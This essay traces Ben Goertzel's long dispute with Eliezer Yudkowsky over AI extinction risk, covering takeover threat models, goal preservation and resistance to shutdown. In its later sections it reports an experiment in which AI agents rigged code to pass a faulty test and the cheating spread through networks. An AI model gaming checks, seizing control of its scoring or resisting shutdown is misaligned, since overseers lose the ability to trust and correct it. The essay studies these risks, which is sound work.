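# Ben Goertzel's low estimates of AI doom and replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky

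## How Goertzel and Yudkowsky came to disagree, 2000 to 2022

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped make human-level machine intelligence a research field. He now leads SingularityNET, a project to build such intelligence through the work of many independent parties. He thinks AI could kill everyone but probably won't, and he expects it to do people a lot of good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has worked on AI safety since about 2000, thinks that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build a machine far smarter than people, everyone on Earth will die.

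Goertzel and Yudkowsky's argument uses several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across domains about as well as a person, including beyond what it was trained on. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and a "hard" takeoff is one too fast for people to stop. Alignment means getting an AI to have and keep goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky's circle used to call an AI with such goals "Friendly". A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Liron Shapira asked Goertzel for his p(doom). Goertzel picked "π percent" and said he didn't find the question very useful.

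### From the mailing lists to OpenCog

Goertzel and Yudkowsky have known each other since the late 1990s, when people interested in thinking machines, mind uploading and the end of ageing argued by email on the Extropy list. Goertzel told Shapira that members disagreed about how far intelligence could exceed the human level. One group expected people, with some upgrades, to stay in charge. Perhaps a tenth of the list, including Goertzel and Yudkowsky, thought it obvious that physics allows minds vastly beyond the human one. A second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), grew out of that minority. Its members could calmly suppose that a superintelligence would be to humans roughly what humans are to an amoeba.

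Goertzel and Yudkowsky started out agreeing about what a superintelligence could do. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky worried less about extinction in those years because he believed that he alone knew how to build a safe one.

In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's company in New York, which was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. He wanted the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalled in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky also showed them Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel sees this as a contradiction that Yudkowsky has never resolved, but someone who thinks that only very careful people should build AGI can consistently ask everyone else to stop. The two stayed on good terms, and Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on engineering safe minds to *Artificial General Intelligence*,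 the 2005 book edited by Goertzel that popularized the term.

The institutional tie came in 2008. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), joined Goertzel's company Novamente in providing seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. He never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, as Goertzel explained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The relationship faded after Michael Vassar took over the institute's leadership from Tyler Emerson, and once the institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. (His 2025 essay puts this spell in the "early aughts". The 2010 account is much closer to the events and ties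 the title to the OpenCog money.)

### The four premises of the Scary Idea

Goertzel wrote the 2010 post because of an argument in the comments on his blog. He had written there about OpenCog, and readers influenced by the institute told him that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone, with one comparing it to committing the Holocaust.

He gave their view a name, "SIAI's Scary Idea": that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He didn't dispute that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe people out. He disputed "highly likely". And he complained that he had found no clear argument for it anywhere, despite having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he put one together himself out of four premises:

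1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values may soon diverge into something with little or no respect for the real ones.
3. Hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably end in a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

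The claims about random minds and fragile values are there to support the last premise. The conclusion then comes from multiplying two probabilities:

P(extinction) ≥ P(hard takeoff) × P(bad outcome, given a hard takeoff without proven friendliness)

The probability of a bad outcome is at least the probability of a hard takeoff multiplied by the probability that a hard takeoff goes badly, because a slow takeoff might go badly too. If both factors are 90%, the product is 81%, and if both are 50%, it is 25%. These figures are illustrations, since Goertzel offered none. Moderate doubt about either factor is enough to undermine the claim that a bad outcome is "highly likely", but getting down to a few percent is harder. If the chance of a hard takeoff is 50%, the chance of it going badly would have to be about 6% for the overall risk to be 3%, and slow takeoffs would have to be safe.

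Goertzel said that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. His verdicts on them varied considerably in strength. In *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, ciphergoth (2010) shared Goertzel's post on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his work, and readers there examined the verdicts closely.

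Goertzel called the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible". He suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages crushing other creatures, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. His stronger answer, which he was already giving in person and would repeat in 2025, was that the claim is irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. That seems right, but it leaves open how reliably builders can produce the mind they intend. A commenter in ciphergoth's thread argued that software nearly always has bugs in the parts its makers haven't tested, and that in a self-improving AGI those parts would include the one that keeps people alive. The commenter added that a test run might itself set off the takeoff. Others thought it absurd to suppose that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test environment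 able to hold it.

Goertzel was more dismissive of the idea that human value is fragile. He judged it fairly robust because it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms. Readers objected that he had misread the worry, which was less about values drifting than about programmers failing to put them into a machine correctly. Goertzel partly grants this later in the same post, where he calls human value nebulous, fuzzy and hard to state. Another reader objected that human values shift over generations, while an AGI might remake the world in weeks.

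Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate its odds with any confidence. He thought it very unlikely until some system had obviously matched the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. A commenter compared this to nuclear fission, in which years of research led to a nearly instantaneous explosion. Advance warning helps only if people learn something from it that still works at the speed of the takeoff.

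Goertzel admitted he had no strong sense of the probability that, after a hard takeoff, an apparently friendly but unproven AGI would lead to an outcome people like. It would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify. Someone this uncertain can decline to accept that a bad outcome is "highly likely", but has no grounds for calling it "unlikely" either.

Goertzel worried more that a nasty person might use an early AGI for mass destruction, or rush to build a superhuman one. One reader asked whether this wasn't simply part of the Scary Idea. Another thought the threats differed in the way a nuclear war differs from a chain reaction that ignites the atmosphere, since policing who holds the technology might prevent the war, but the only defence against the chain reaction is never to start it.

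### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

The institute proposed finding a provably friendly design before building anything. Goertzel doubted that such a design could exist. He pointed out that any proof about the real world rests on assumptions, so "provably non-dangerous" can at most mean that safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable.

One of those assumptions is that current physics is right. A theorem about a program describes a mathematical computer, and a real computer behaves like it only to the extent that this assumption holds. Physics has been revised before, so there is little reason to count on the current version. A proof also cannot rule out surprises from outside its model. His example was an alien race waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat us.

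Even if somebody proved that a certain architecture will always pursue goal G, nobody knows how to define "friendliness to humans" as a precise G, because people grasp their own values mostly through practice, empathy and remembered episodes. Goertzel thought an AGI would learn those values best by dealing with people in real life, but learning that way comes with no guarantees. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI works out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Goertzel considered it fine science fiction and "incredibly infeasible".

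His most technical doubt concerned computing power. He had sketched GOLEM, a design for an AI that might keep its original goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, but it would need far too much computation to run. He suspected that the problem was general, and that any system reaching high intelligence on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some fundamental degree. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work, and had no theorem to support it.

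Several readers in ciphergoth's thread thought Goertzel was attacking a demand Yudkowsky had never made, that designers guarantee the finished machine could do no harm. As they understood it, Yudkowsky wanted builders to understand human values properly before they began, and he wanted the AI to be able to prove to itself, whenever it changed its own code, that the new version would keep the old goals. If they were right, Goertzel's points about aliens and future physics lose most of their force. His point about computing power still applies, because GOLEM was meant to keep an AI's goals intact through self-modification.

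One commenter added that if no course of action can be known to be good, that is no reason to favor one that isn't known to be good. Someone replied that a plan with some chance of working is still better than a flawless plan with none, though neither had a way to estimate that chance.

### Must a risk be likely to justify caution?

Goertzel's alternative in 2010 was for researchers to build early-stage AGIs (he mentions artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers), study their ethics along with their cognition, and work toward a theory from the results. Humanity would then choose collectively whether to go ahead with a system capable of hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going awry. He therefore left a pause open, but only after the evidence had been gathered. The plan depends on the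 early systems not undergoing a hard takeoff while people study them, so it relies heavily on his judgement about when a hard takeoff becomes possible.

He also weighed the harm of delaying AGI. People die every day of things that AGI might cure. Nanotechnology and biotechnology could also wipe out humanity, and he suspected that unaided human minds might not cope with them. He believed that nobody would voluntarily halt the race to build AGI, whatever he did with his own career.

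One reader was willing to let much of this stand and still thought him wrong. Goertzel had written that pointing out a scary possibility is very different from having an argument that it's likely. For the purpose of a decision, the reader replied, possible and likely differ only in degree, and what counts is the probability multiplied by the stakes. Say that continuing AGI development is worth +1 if all goes well and −1,000,000 if it ends humanity, while stopping to work on safety theory is worth 0. At a 1% chance of extinction, continuing is worth

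0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999.

Even if Goertzel gives only a 1% chance that the argument behind that figure is sound, continuing still comes out at about −99, and stopping is still the better choice. With these stakes, going ahead makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below roughly one in a million, which is far below π percent.

Another reader called this Pascal's wager, the old argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, but the comparison is weak. The wager fails because it is based on one tiny probability and leaves out rival possibilities that are just as likely. Events with a 1% chance, however, happen all the time, and people sensibly plan for them.

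A better objection is that the calculation gives stopping a value of exactly zero, which assumes humanity is safe once the cautious builders stop. Stopping also carries a chance of extinction, because a less careful group could build advanced AI first or some other technology could kill everyone. With stakes this lopsided, the choice depends almost entirely on which chance of extinction is larger. If the chance is 1% for building and 2% for stopping, building is the better choice. Goertzel's remark that the race won't halt is a claim about the risk of stopping, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate of that risk.

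The expected-value reply shows that the lack of proof that disaster is likely isn't enough to justify carrying on. A person can reject the Scary Idea entirely and still want Goertzel to slow down. But the reply doesn't support the claim he had set out to attack, that disaster is "highly likely", and it can't settle whether his slowing down would make anyone safer.

Estimates were scarce, and people compared them carelessly, which is still easy to do with estimates of p(doom). A commenter compared a poll from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which put the risk from machine intelligence at 5%, with a far more confident figure that Yudkowsky had given in 2005. Someone pointed out that the two measured different things. The poll covered the chance that AI arrives and is unfriendly, while Yudkowsky was estimating the chance that it is unfriendly if it arrives and Novamente, Goertzel's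 company, finishes first.

### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

Goertzel saw his opponents' appeal to caution as a retreat from their argument. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) records his discussion of the dispute with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, between January and March of that year. Goertzel described a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer and Muehlhauser's co-author, told students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that he and others wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she then fell back on "better safe than sorry".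 He said he had had much the same exchange with half a dozen people over the years, including Yudkowsky.

Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. He said he would stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser gave him much of what he wanted. He wrote that the idea was commonly held at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. His concession was about the literature in 2012, and it leaves open whether the idea is true.

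The deeper disagreement was about goals. Goertzel imagined a superintelligence whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, and called that goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked by whose standards it was stupid. He saw no reason for such a machine to change its goal, and cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs will try to preserve the goals they have. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds must rely partly on implicit processes entangled with the world around them, and will naturally drift from some goals toward others. He had a strong intuition that they would drift away from goals like the Mickey Mouse one, but granted that he had no rigorous argument for this. He added that the institute had no rigorous argument that its single-minded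 superintelligence was possible. But such drift could also lead a mind away from kind goals, unless something about intelligence pulls it in the right direction, and Goertzel had said in 2010 that he wasn't sure of that.

When the conversation resumed in April, Muehlhauser raised a newer argument, the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel called the thesis misguided. He said it might be true, but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He had made the same objection in 2010, that showing something is possible doesn't show that anyone should expect it.

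One reader of the first dialogue thought that people on LessWrong tended to imagine an AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel tended to imagine something at least partly like a person, and that each side therefore found the other's confidence baffling. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was a longer and more formal treatment of the danger, but it didn't persuade Goertzel. He wrote in his 2025 essay that Yudkowsky had already aired every idea in it, and more thoroughly.

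## What kind of AGI Goertzel has expected since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Goertzel didn't sign the letter. *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (Mindplex, 2023) quoted him on 30 March as saying that pausing a technology, like suspending free speech, needs a very strong justification.

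In a fuller answer on 26 April, *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued that LLMs couldn't become AGI, so a pause would delay a useful product without stopping a dangerous mind. He also thought humanity was at least as likely to die out without AGI as because of it. He gave no percentage, and there seems to be no figure from him on record for 2023 to 2025. The closest is a line he borrowed from the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who put the chance that people will die at perhaps 10% if someone builds AGI and 100% if nobody does. But the 100% refers to individuals dying of old age rather than to extinction, so comparing the two numbers requires deciding how much the survival of later generations matters.

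Goertzel expected AGI to arrive around 2029. He thought it would have changeable goals, be built from more than LLMs, and have no single owner. He offered this description instead of a numerical probability of doom.

### Open-ended intelligence

The usual formal definitions treat intelligence as success at reaching goals. In the version by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, an agent receives observations from an environment, chooses actions and collects rewards. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does across all computable environments:

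intelligence = Σ w(μ) × V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and w(μ) is that environment's weight in the sum. A reward maximiser is an agent that acts to make one fixed score as high as possible.

Goertzel had used a very similar definition since 1991. In Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), *OpenCog Hyperon*, he credits David Weinbaum, who wrote his doctoral thesis in Brussels on intelligence, with loosening his attachment to it. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition assumes an agent that is already separate from its surroundings and has abilities and a goal that makes some states better than others. They argue that real minds acquire all of this gradually, as a baby does when it learns to talk. Weinbaum and Veitas call that process open-ended intelligence, and they consider finding or forming a problem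 as much a part of intelligence as solving it.

In October 2023, Goertzel described an open-ended intelligence as a self-organising system with two drives. These are individuation, or staying in existence and maintaining a boundary with everything else, and self-transcendence, or growing into something beyond what it was. He said that goals emerge in the process, and that the system may for a time behave much like a maximiser of one of them, but the same process can then dissolve that goal and produce another. Goertzel said this resembled his own life, in which he often drops goals while pursuing them. He also called the theory partly impressionistic.

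In a mid-2023 podcast interview, which Chace wrote up in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel said Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence will maximise reward and tamper with its own reward function. Goertzel could see how Yudkowsky's frightening conclusion follows from that assumption, but he rejected the assumption. He thought a rigidly goal-driven design was much less likely to reach superintelligence than an open-ended one.

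That denial answers less of Yudkowsky's worry than it seems to. His worry doesn't require a fixed score, only a system that is extremely good at getting whatever it currently wants and that wants something incompatible with people's survival. Shapira made a version of this point in 2026, when he predicted a "Moore's law" for goal achievement. He argued that AIs will rapidly get better at steering the world toward chosen outcomes, and that because everyone shares one world, one agent's success can be another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, and said that pursuing goals and accumulating resources would probably seem silly to a superintelligence. Yet he agreed that its measurable power to achieve goals would grow exponentially. He compared this to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter at playground games, which is real but hardly sums up his life.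 But his daughter is safe with him because he loves her, and his lack of interest in winning at tag wouldn't protect her if he didn't.

Individuation also weakens Goertzel's case for a low risk of doom, because a mind that works to stay in existence has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever else it wants.

Goertzel told Shapira that people couldn't keep a superintelligence to a narrow task for long, because somebody would connect it to something else and the combined system would start to grow. Asked whether a drive toward self-transcendence made AI safer, he called the question weird, then said that on the whole it did. He saw the alternative as permanently fixing the 2026 values of one slice of society in something immensely powerful. That is a good reason to want an AI whose values can develop, but it doesn't show that they will develop well.

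### Is indifference enough to kill?

In the mid-2023 interview Goertzel also said that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to people. He meant this as disagreement with Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's argument is about an indifferent AI. Goertzel had quoted him that April on an AI that neither loves nor hates you but "can use your atoms for something else". A superintelligence will need energy and matter for whatever it is doing, and that matter includes people's bodies, their farms and the air they breathe. An AI that places no value on people has no reason to leave them enough to live on.

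Goertzel replied that people don't rescue each ant when they build a house, but they do try to keep insect species from dying out, and they set aside wilderness where animals flourish. People do this because some of them care about other species or depend on them. Nature reserves therefore show what a little concern can achieve, but they aren't evidence of how an indifferent mind would act.

He returned to the ant comparison in late 2024, in an interview for TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*. He said he could imagine an AI being as indifferent to people as people often are to animals, but he didn't see why that was "overwhelmingly likely". He said people are mostly building AI systems to help and like people, and he saw no reason for the systems to turn on people as soon as they became twice as smart. Around September 2025, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather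 of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he hoped a superintelligence would treat people as park managers treat the squirrels in Yellowstone, letting them run their own lives but stepping in if there were a plague. In 2026 he told Shapira that superintelligences would care about people by default "if we do it right".

Goertzel at least answers Yudkowsky in his later statements, but not in the one from 2023, because an indifferent mind with the power to rebuild the planet would probably kill people as a side effect. A low estimate of extinction is justified only if builders give an AGI some positive concern for people and that concern lasts.

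### AGI around 2029, and superintelligence within a year

Goertzel's estimate of when human-level AGI will arrive has hardly changed since 2023. In April of that year he endorsed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that it would arrive by 2029, which Kurzweil had made in 2005 by extrapolating the growth of computing power. In late 2024 Goertzel said it was three to five years away. In September 2025 he said 2029, plus or minus two or three years, and in 2026 he kept 2029 as his central estimate, with 2027 and 2032 as plausible alternatives.

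Goertzel has always disagreed with Kurzweil about how soon radically superhuman AI will follow human-level AI. Kurzweil expected it only in 2045. Goertzel said in April 2023 that the gap should be a few years at most, and in September 2025 that it could be anything from weeks to years. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected AI to be significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching the human level, and far beyond that level after another year or two.

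He reasons that a human-level AGI could read and rewrite its own code. He thinks better software alone would make it 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same machines, and that better chips could add roughly another 100-fold gain within a year or two, for a combined gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times. He said months instead of a week only because the AGI might be cautious about altering itself.

In 2010 Goertzel couldn't estimate the probability of a hard takeoff, and that uncertainty was one of his main arguments against the Scary Idea. He now expects something close to a hard takeoff, since governments and companies would have very little time to agree on stopping it. By the 2010 formula, if the chance of a hard takeoff is 80%, the overall risk is 3% only if a hard takeoff has less than a 4% chance of going badly. His optimism therefore depends heavily on what the first AGI is like, because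 people may not have long to correct it.

### Why LLMs won't be enough, and what Hyperon adds

Goertzel doesn't think the first AGI will be an LLM. In January 2023 he called ChatGPT "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress toward AGI, and in October 2024 he called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a big step, though not exactly in that direction. He explained in April 2023 that an LLM synthesises a response from similar requests and their answers, and that it appears general because the web covers almost everything. He thought LLMs were weak at real invention, highly novel situations and long chains of original reasoning, and that one trained only on music up to 1900 would never come up with jazz. He also endorsed cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's challenge to train an LLM on text from before some year and show that it can discover a scientific principle found later. He concluded that LLMs posed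 about as much of a threat as Reddit or TikTok.

In 2026 he still told Shapira that LLMs "in a shallow way recombine" what people feed them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a result from the same year that makes this hard to maintain, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Nobody had written that disproof down before, so the model could not have looked it up. The disproof may well combine known techniques, as human proofs do, but the combination isn't shallow, because specialists had missed it.

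Goertzel has a partial defence. He pointed out to Shapira that AI systems for mathematics and programming run an LLM in a loop with other software, such as a proof checker, which keeps the LLM tied to reality. The credit might therefore go to the whole system rather than to the LLM alone. But companies build and sell the whole system, so his comparison with Reddit still fails.

His other objections are mainly about learning, not creativity. Companies train an LLM and then freeze it, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. Training a network on new material can also erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Disproving a conjecture doesn't show that an AI has overcome either limitation.

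Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, is Goertzel's attempt at a broader design. It combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which all work on one shared network of knowledge. The neural part, which can include an LLM, recognises patterns. A logic engine draws explicit inferences, and evolutionary learning produces variations on ideas or programs and keeps the better ones. Each method can use the others' results directly because they all change the shared network. Programs written in Hyperon's own language, MeTTa, can rewrite themselves.

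Goertzel also wants to replace backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. He favors predictive coding, in which each neuron can learn separately, so a network could keep updating itself while in use. He told Info-Tech Research Group in 2025 that nobody had yet made this work at a huge scale.

The evidence for Hyperon is still thin. By 2026 his team had a prototype called OmegaCLAW, an agent that combines an ordinary LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. Goertzel found that it remembered users and its own past better than similar agents, but he was judging by how it felt to use. It sometimes misread what people wanted. It also occasionally disabled itself, so the team had it test changes on a clone first.

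Hyperon affects Goertzel's view of the risk as well as his forecast. He told Info-Tech Research Group that LLMs have no built-in understanding of self and other, and so aren't designed to be moral agents. He intends Hyperon to be different. If he is right, the success of LLM-based systems weakens his case for optimism, because the first AGI could come from the kind of design he trusts less.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

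Goertzel wants AGI to run on machines all over the world, with open code and no central owner. He argued to TechRadar in 2024 that any single owner has narrow interests and will shape the AGI's mind to serve them. He points to Linux and the internet as powerful technologies that no single company or state controls.

In October 2025 Goertzel added that decentralised AGI would be technically safer, for reasons similar to why open-source software is often safer than closed software. When anyone can read a program, more people can find its faults. The comparison is weaker for AGI, because reading a neural network's code reveals little about what it has learned, and a fault can be repaired after release only if people survive it. Anyone with a copy of the AGI could also remove its safeguards.

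Shapira objected in 2026 that giving many groups superhuman AI doesn't obviously produce a balance of power. Some arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that the others can't stop. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

With a single group it would be 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and Goertzel would say that the risk from one all-powerful owner is far higher than 0.1%. He would also expect the other groups to stop many of the attempts. The risk then depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group in 2025 that there was no analytical theory to settle whether a decentralised network was safer than a few powerful leaders.

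Goertzel told Shapira that after superintelligence arrives, he expects the AIs to form a "mindplex", something more unified than a society but less unified than one mind. Yudkowsky coined the word for him. Members of a mindplex could exchange parts of their minds directly. Goertzel said there was a pretty strong mathematical and computational argument that cooperation is more efficient than conflict, because agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who hide them.

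Even if that is true of the group, each member may still do better by cheating. Say two AIs gain 3 each if both share what they know and 1 each if both hide it, but an AI that hides while the other shares gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The total is largest when both share, but each AI gains more by hiding, whatever the other does. Members of a mindplex might avoid this by inspecting one another's minds, which would help them trust one another but wouldn't give them a reason to cooperate with people. Goertzel granted that a mindplex could be malevolent, and when Shapira asked about selfish AIs, he fell back on the idea of building each one to care.

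Close connections also let bad behavior spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, and told them not to rig their code to pass it. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbors' code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds when planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment with small teams, warnings were much less effective once an automatic check had accepted the cheat. Despite the warnings, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the shared record included no verdict.

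These agents shared their work freely, as Goertzel recommends, which is how the cheating spread. The result is evidence against assuming that cooperating AIs will correct one another by default. It is much weaker evidence about a mindplex of superintelligences, because all the agents in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model, whereas Goertzel imagines many different systems, and none of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Using different models might help, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it a teammate's accepted cheat. The experiments don't support central control either, because a single company can run thousands of agents that copy one another.

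Goertzel has a stake in how AGI develops. He leads SingularityNET and is launching OpenBGI, a venture to build Hyperon and sell services based on it. He expects customers' payments to create demand for the ASI cryptocurrency token, whose market value was $541 million when he spoke to Shapira. In 2026, he appealed for partners and capital in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, citing a "twelve-to-eighteen-month window" for deploying the first human-level AGI, which seems to put it earlier than 2029. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research, Goertzel said yes, because he thought his own group would reach AGI first.

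Goertzel's business benefits if people believe that LLMs fall short and that decentralised AGI is safer, which is a reason to want evidence from people outside the business. His beliefs may still be sincere. In 1995, 22 years before SingularityNET issued its first token, he posted a web page announcing that he would one day run for US president as a "decentralizationist".

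## The 2025 reply to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its full thesis, as quoted by the national-security site Lawfare, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", a condition the title omits. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) includes the same condition but uses slightly softer wording, calling human extinction "the expected outcome".

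The condition comes from how companies make modern AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted". Programmers write out the steps that ordinary software follows. To make an LLM, engineers start with billions of random numbers and an algorithm called gradient descent. The algorithm measures how far the model's output falls short of what the training rewards, adjusts each number in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the training tasks and the scoring but not the final numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue.

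This matters because different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Suppose one AI gives helpful answers because it cares about people, and another because helpful answers score well. Both get the same scores. They behave differently only when they have options that their trainers never tested, such as taking control of the scoring. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there are too many ways for an AI to do well in training, and that too few of them avoid catastrophe.

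Goertzel published his reply on 1 October 2025. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have answered it directly, but the book's supplement addresses most of his arguments. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, responded to another reviewer, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

### From "can't rule it out" to "almost certain"

As in 2010, Goertzel's main complaint is that Yudkowsky jumps from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI will almost certainly kill everyone". He accepts that nobody can rule out what his friend and fellow AGI researcher Hugo de Garis calls "Gigadeath". But he thinks Yudkowsky's near certainty reflects a failure of imagination, both about what intelligence is and about people's ability to shape it.

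The complaint was stronger in 2012, when Muehlhauser admitted that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea. The book does have an argument about training for getting from "might" to "will", and Goertzel's essay barely engages with it.

Still, that argument doesn't obviously establish near-certainty. Training doesn't pick at random among all the systems that would score well. Countless parameter settings would let a network label every training photo correctly but get new photos wrong, yet trained networks usually label new photos well. A large number of bad possibilities therefore doesn't make a bad result probable. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that new photos resemble the old ones, whereas a superintelligence would face choices unlike anything in its training. That is a good reason not to rely on its good behavior carrying over, but it doesn't establish how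 often that behavior would fail to carry over.

The conclusion also depends on several steps. MIRI argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%.

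Getting to 95% requires about 98% for each. These percentages are illustrative, not MIRI's. Modest doubts therefore make "everyone dies" an overstatement, but the resulting probability is still far above π percent.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim complete certainty. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he and Soares reject the figure of "99.999" percent that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had attributed to him, and call that much confidence insane. They also write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field, so their case for stopping doesn't require the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

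### Mind children

Goertzel says people will actually build "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He names three things builders can control: the AGI's cognitive architecture, who owns it, and the work that shapes its early experience. He would rather the AGI learned from work in education, healthcare and science than from maximising a company's profit or an army's success.

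Yudkowsky and Soares take up a version of this in the book's online supplement. They ask whether learning from human data makes an AI more likely to care about the things humans care about, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to chatbots that seem to keep psychotic users psychotic, which nobody intended. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they add that an AI can imitate kindness without being kind, just as it can imitate a drunk person without becoming drunk.

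The monkeys are a poor comparison and weaken the argument, because gradient descent isn't random typing. It regularly hits targets that chance never would, and an LLM can learn to reproduce long passages of *Hamlet*. But kindness is harder to verify than a copy of *Hamlet*, which a trainer can check letter by letter, because the trainer can check only the behavior and has to guess at the motive.

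Goertzel can also say that people could survive a wider range of AI values than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. An AI would only need enough concern for people to leave them alone, not exactly their values. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar argument through a dialogue between two alien birds whose species feels strongly that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that other aliens, once rich enough to travel among the stars, could easily spare a little for correct nests. The other replies that those aliens wouldn't care about nests even a little.

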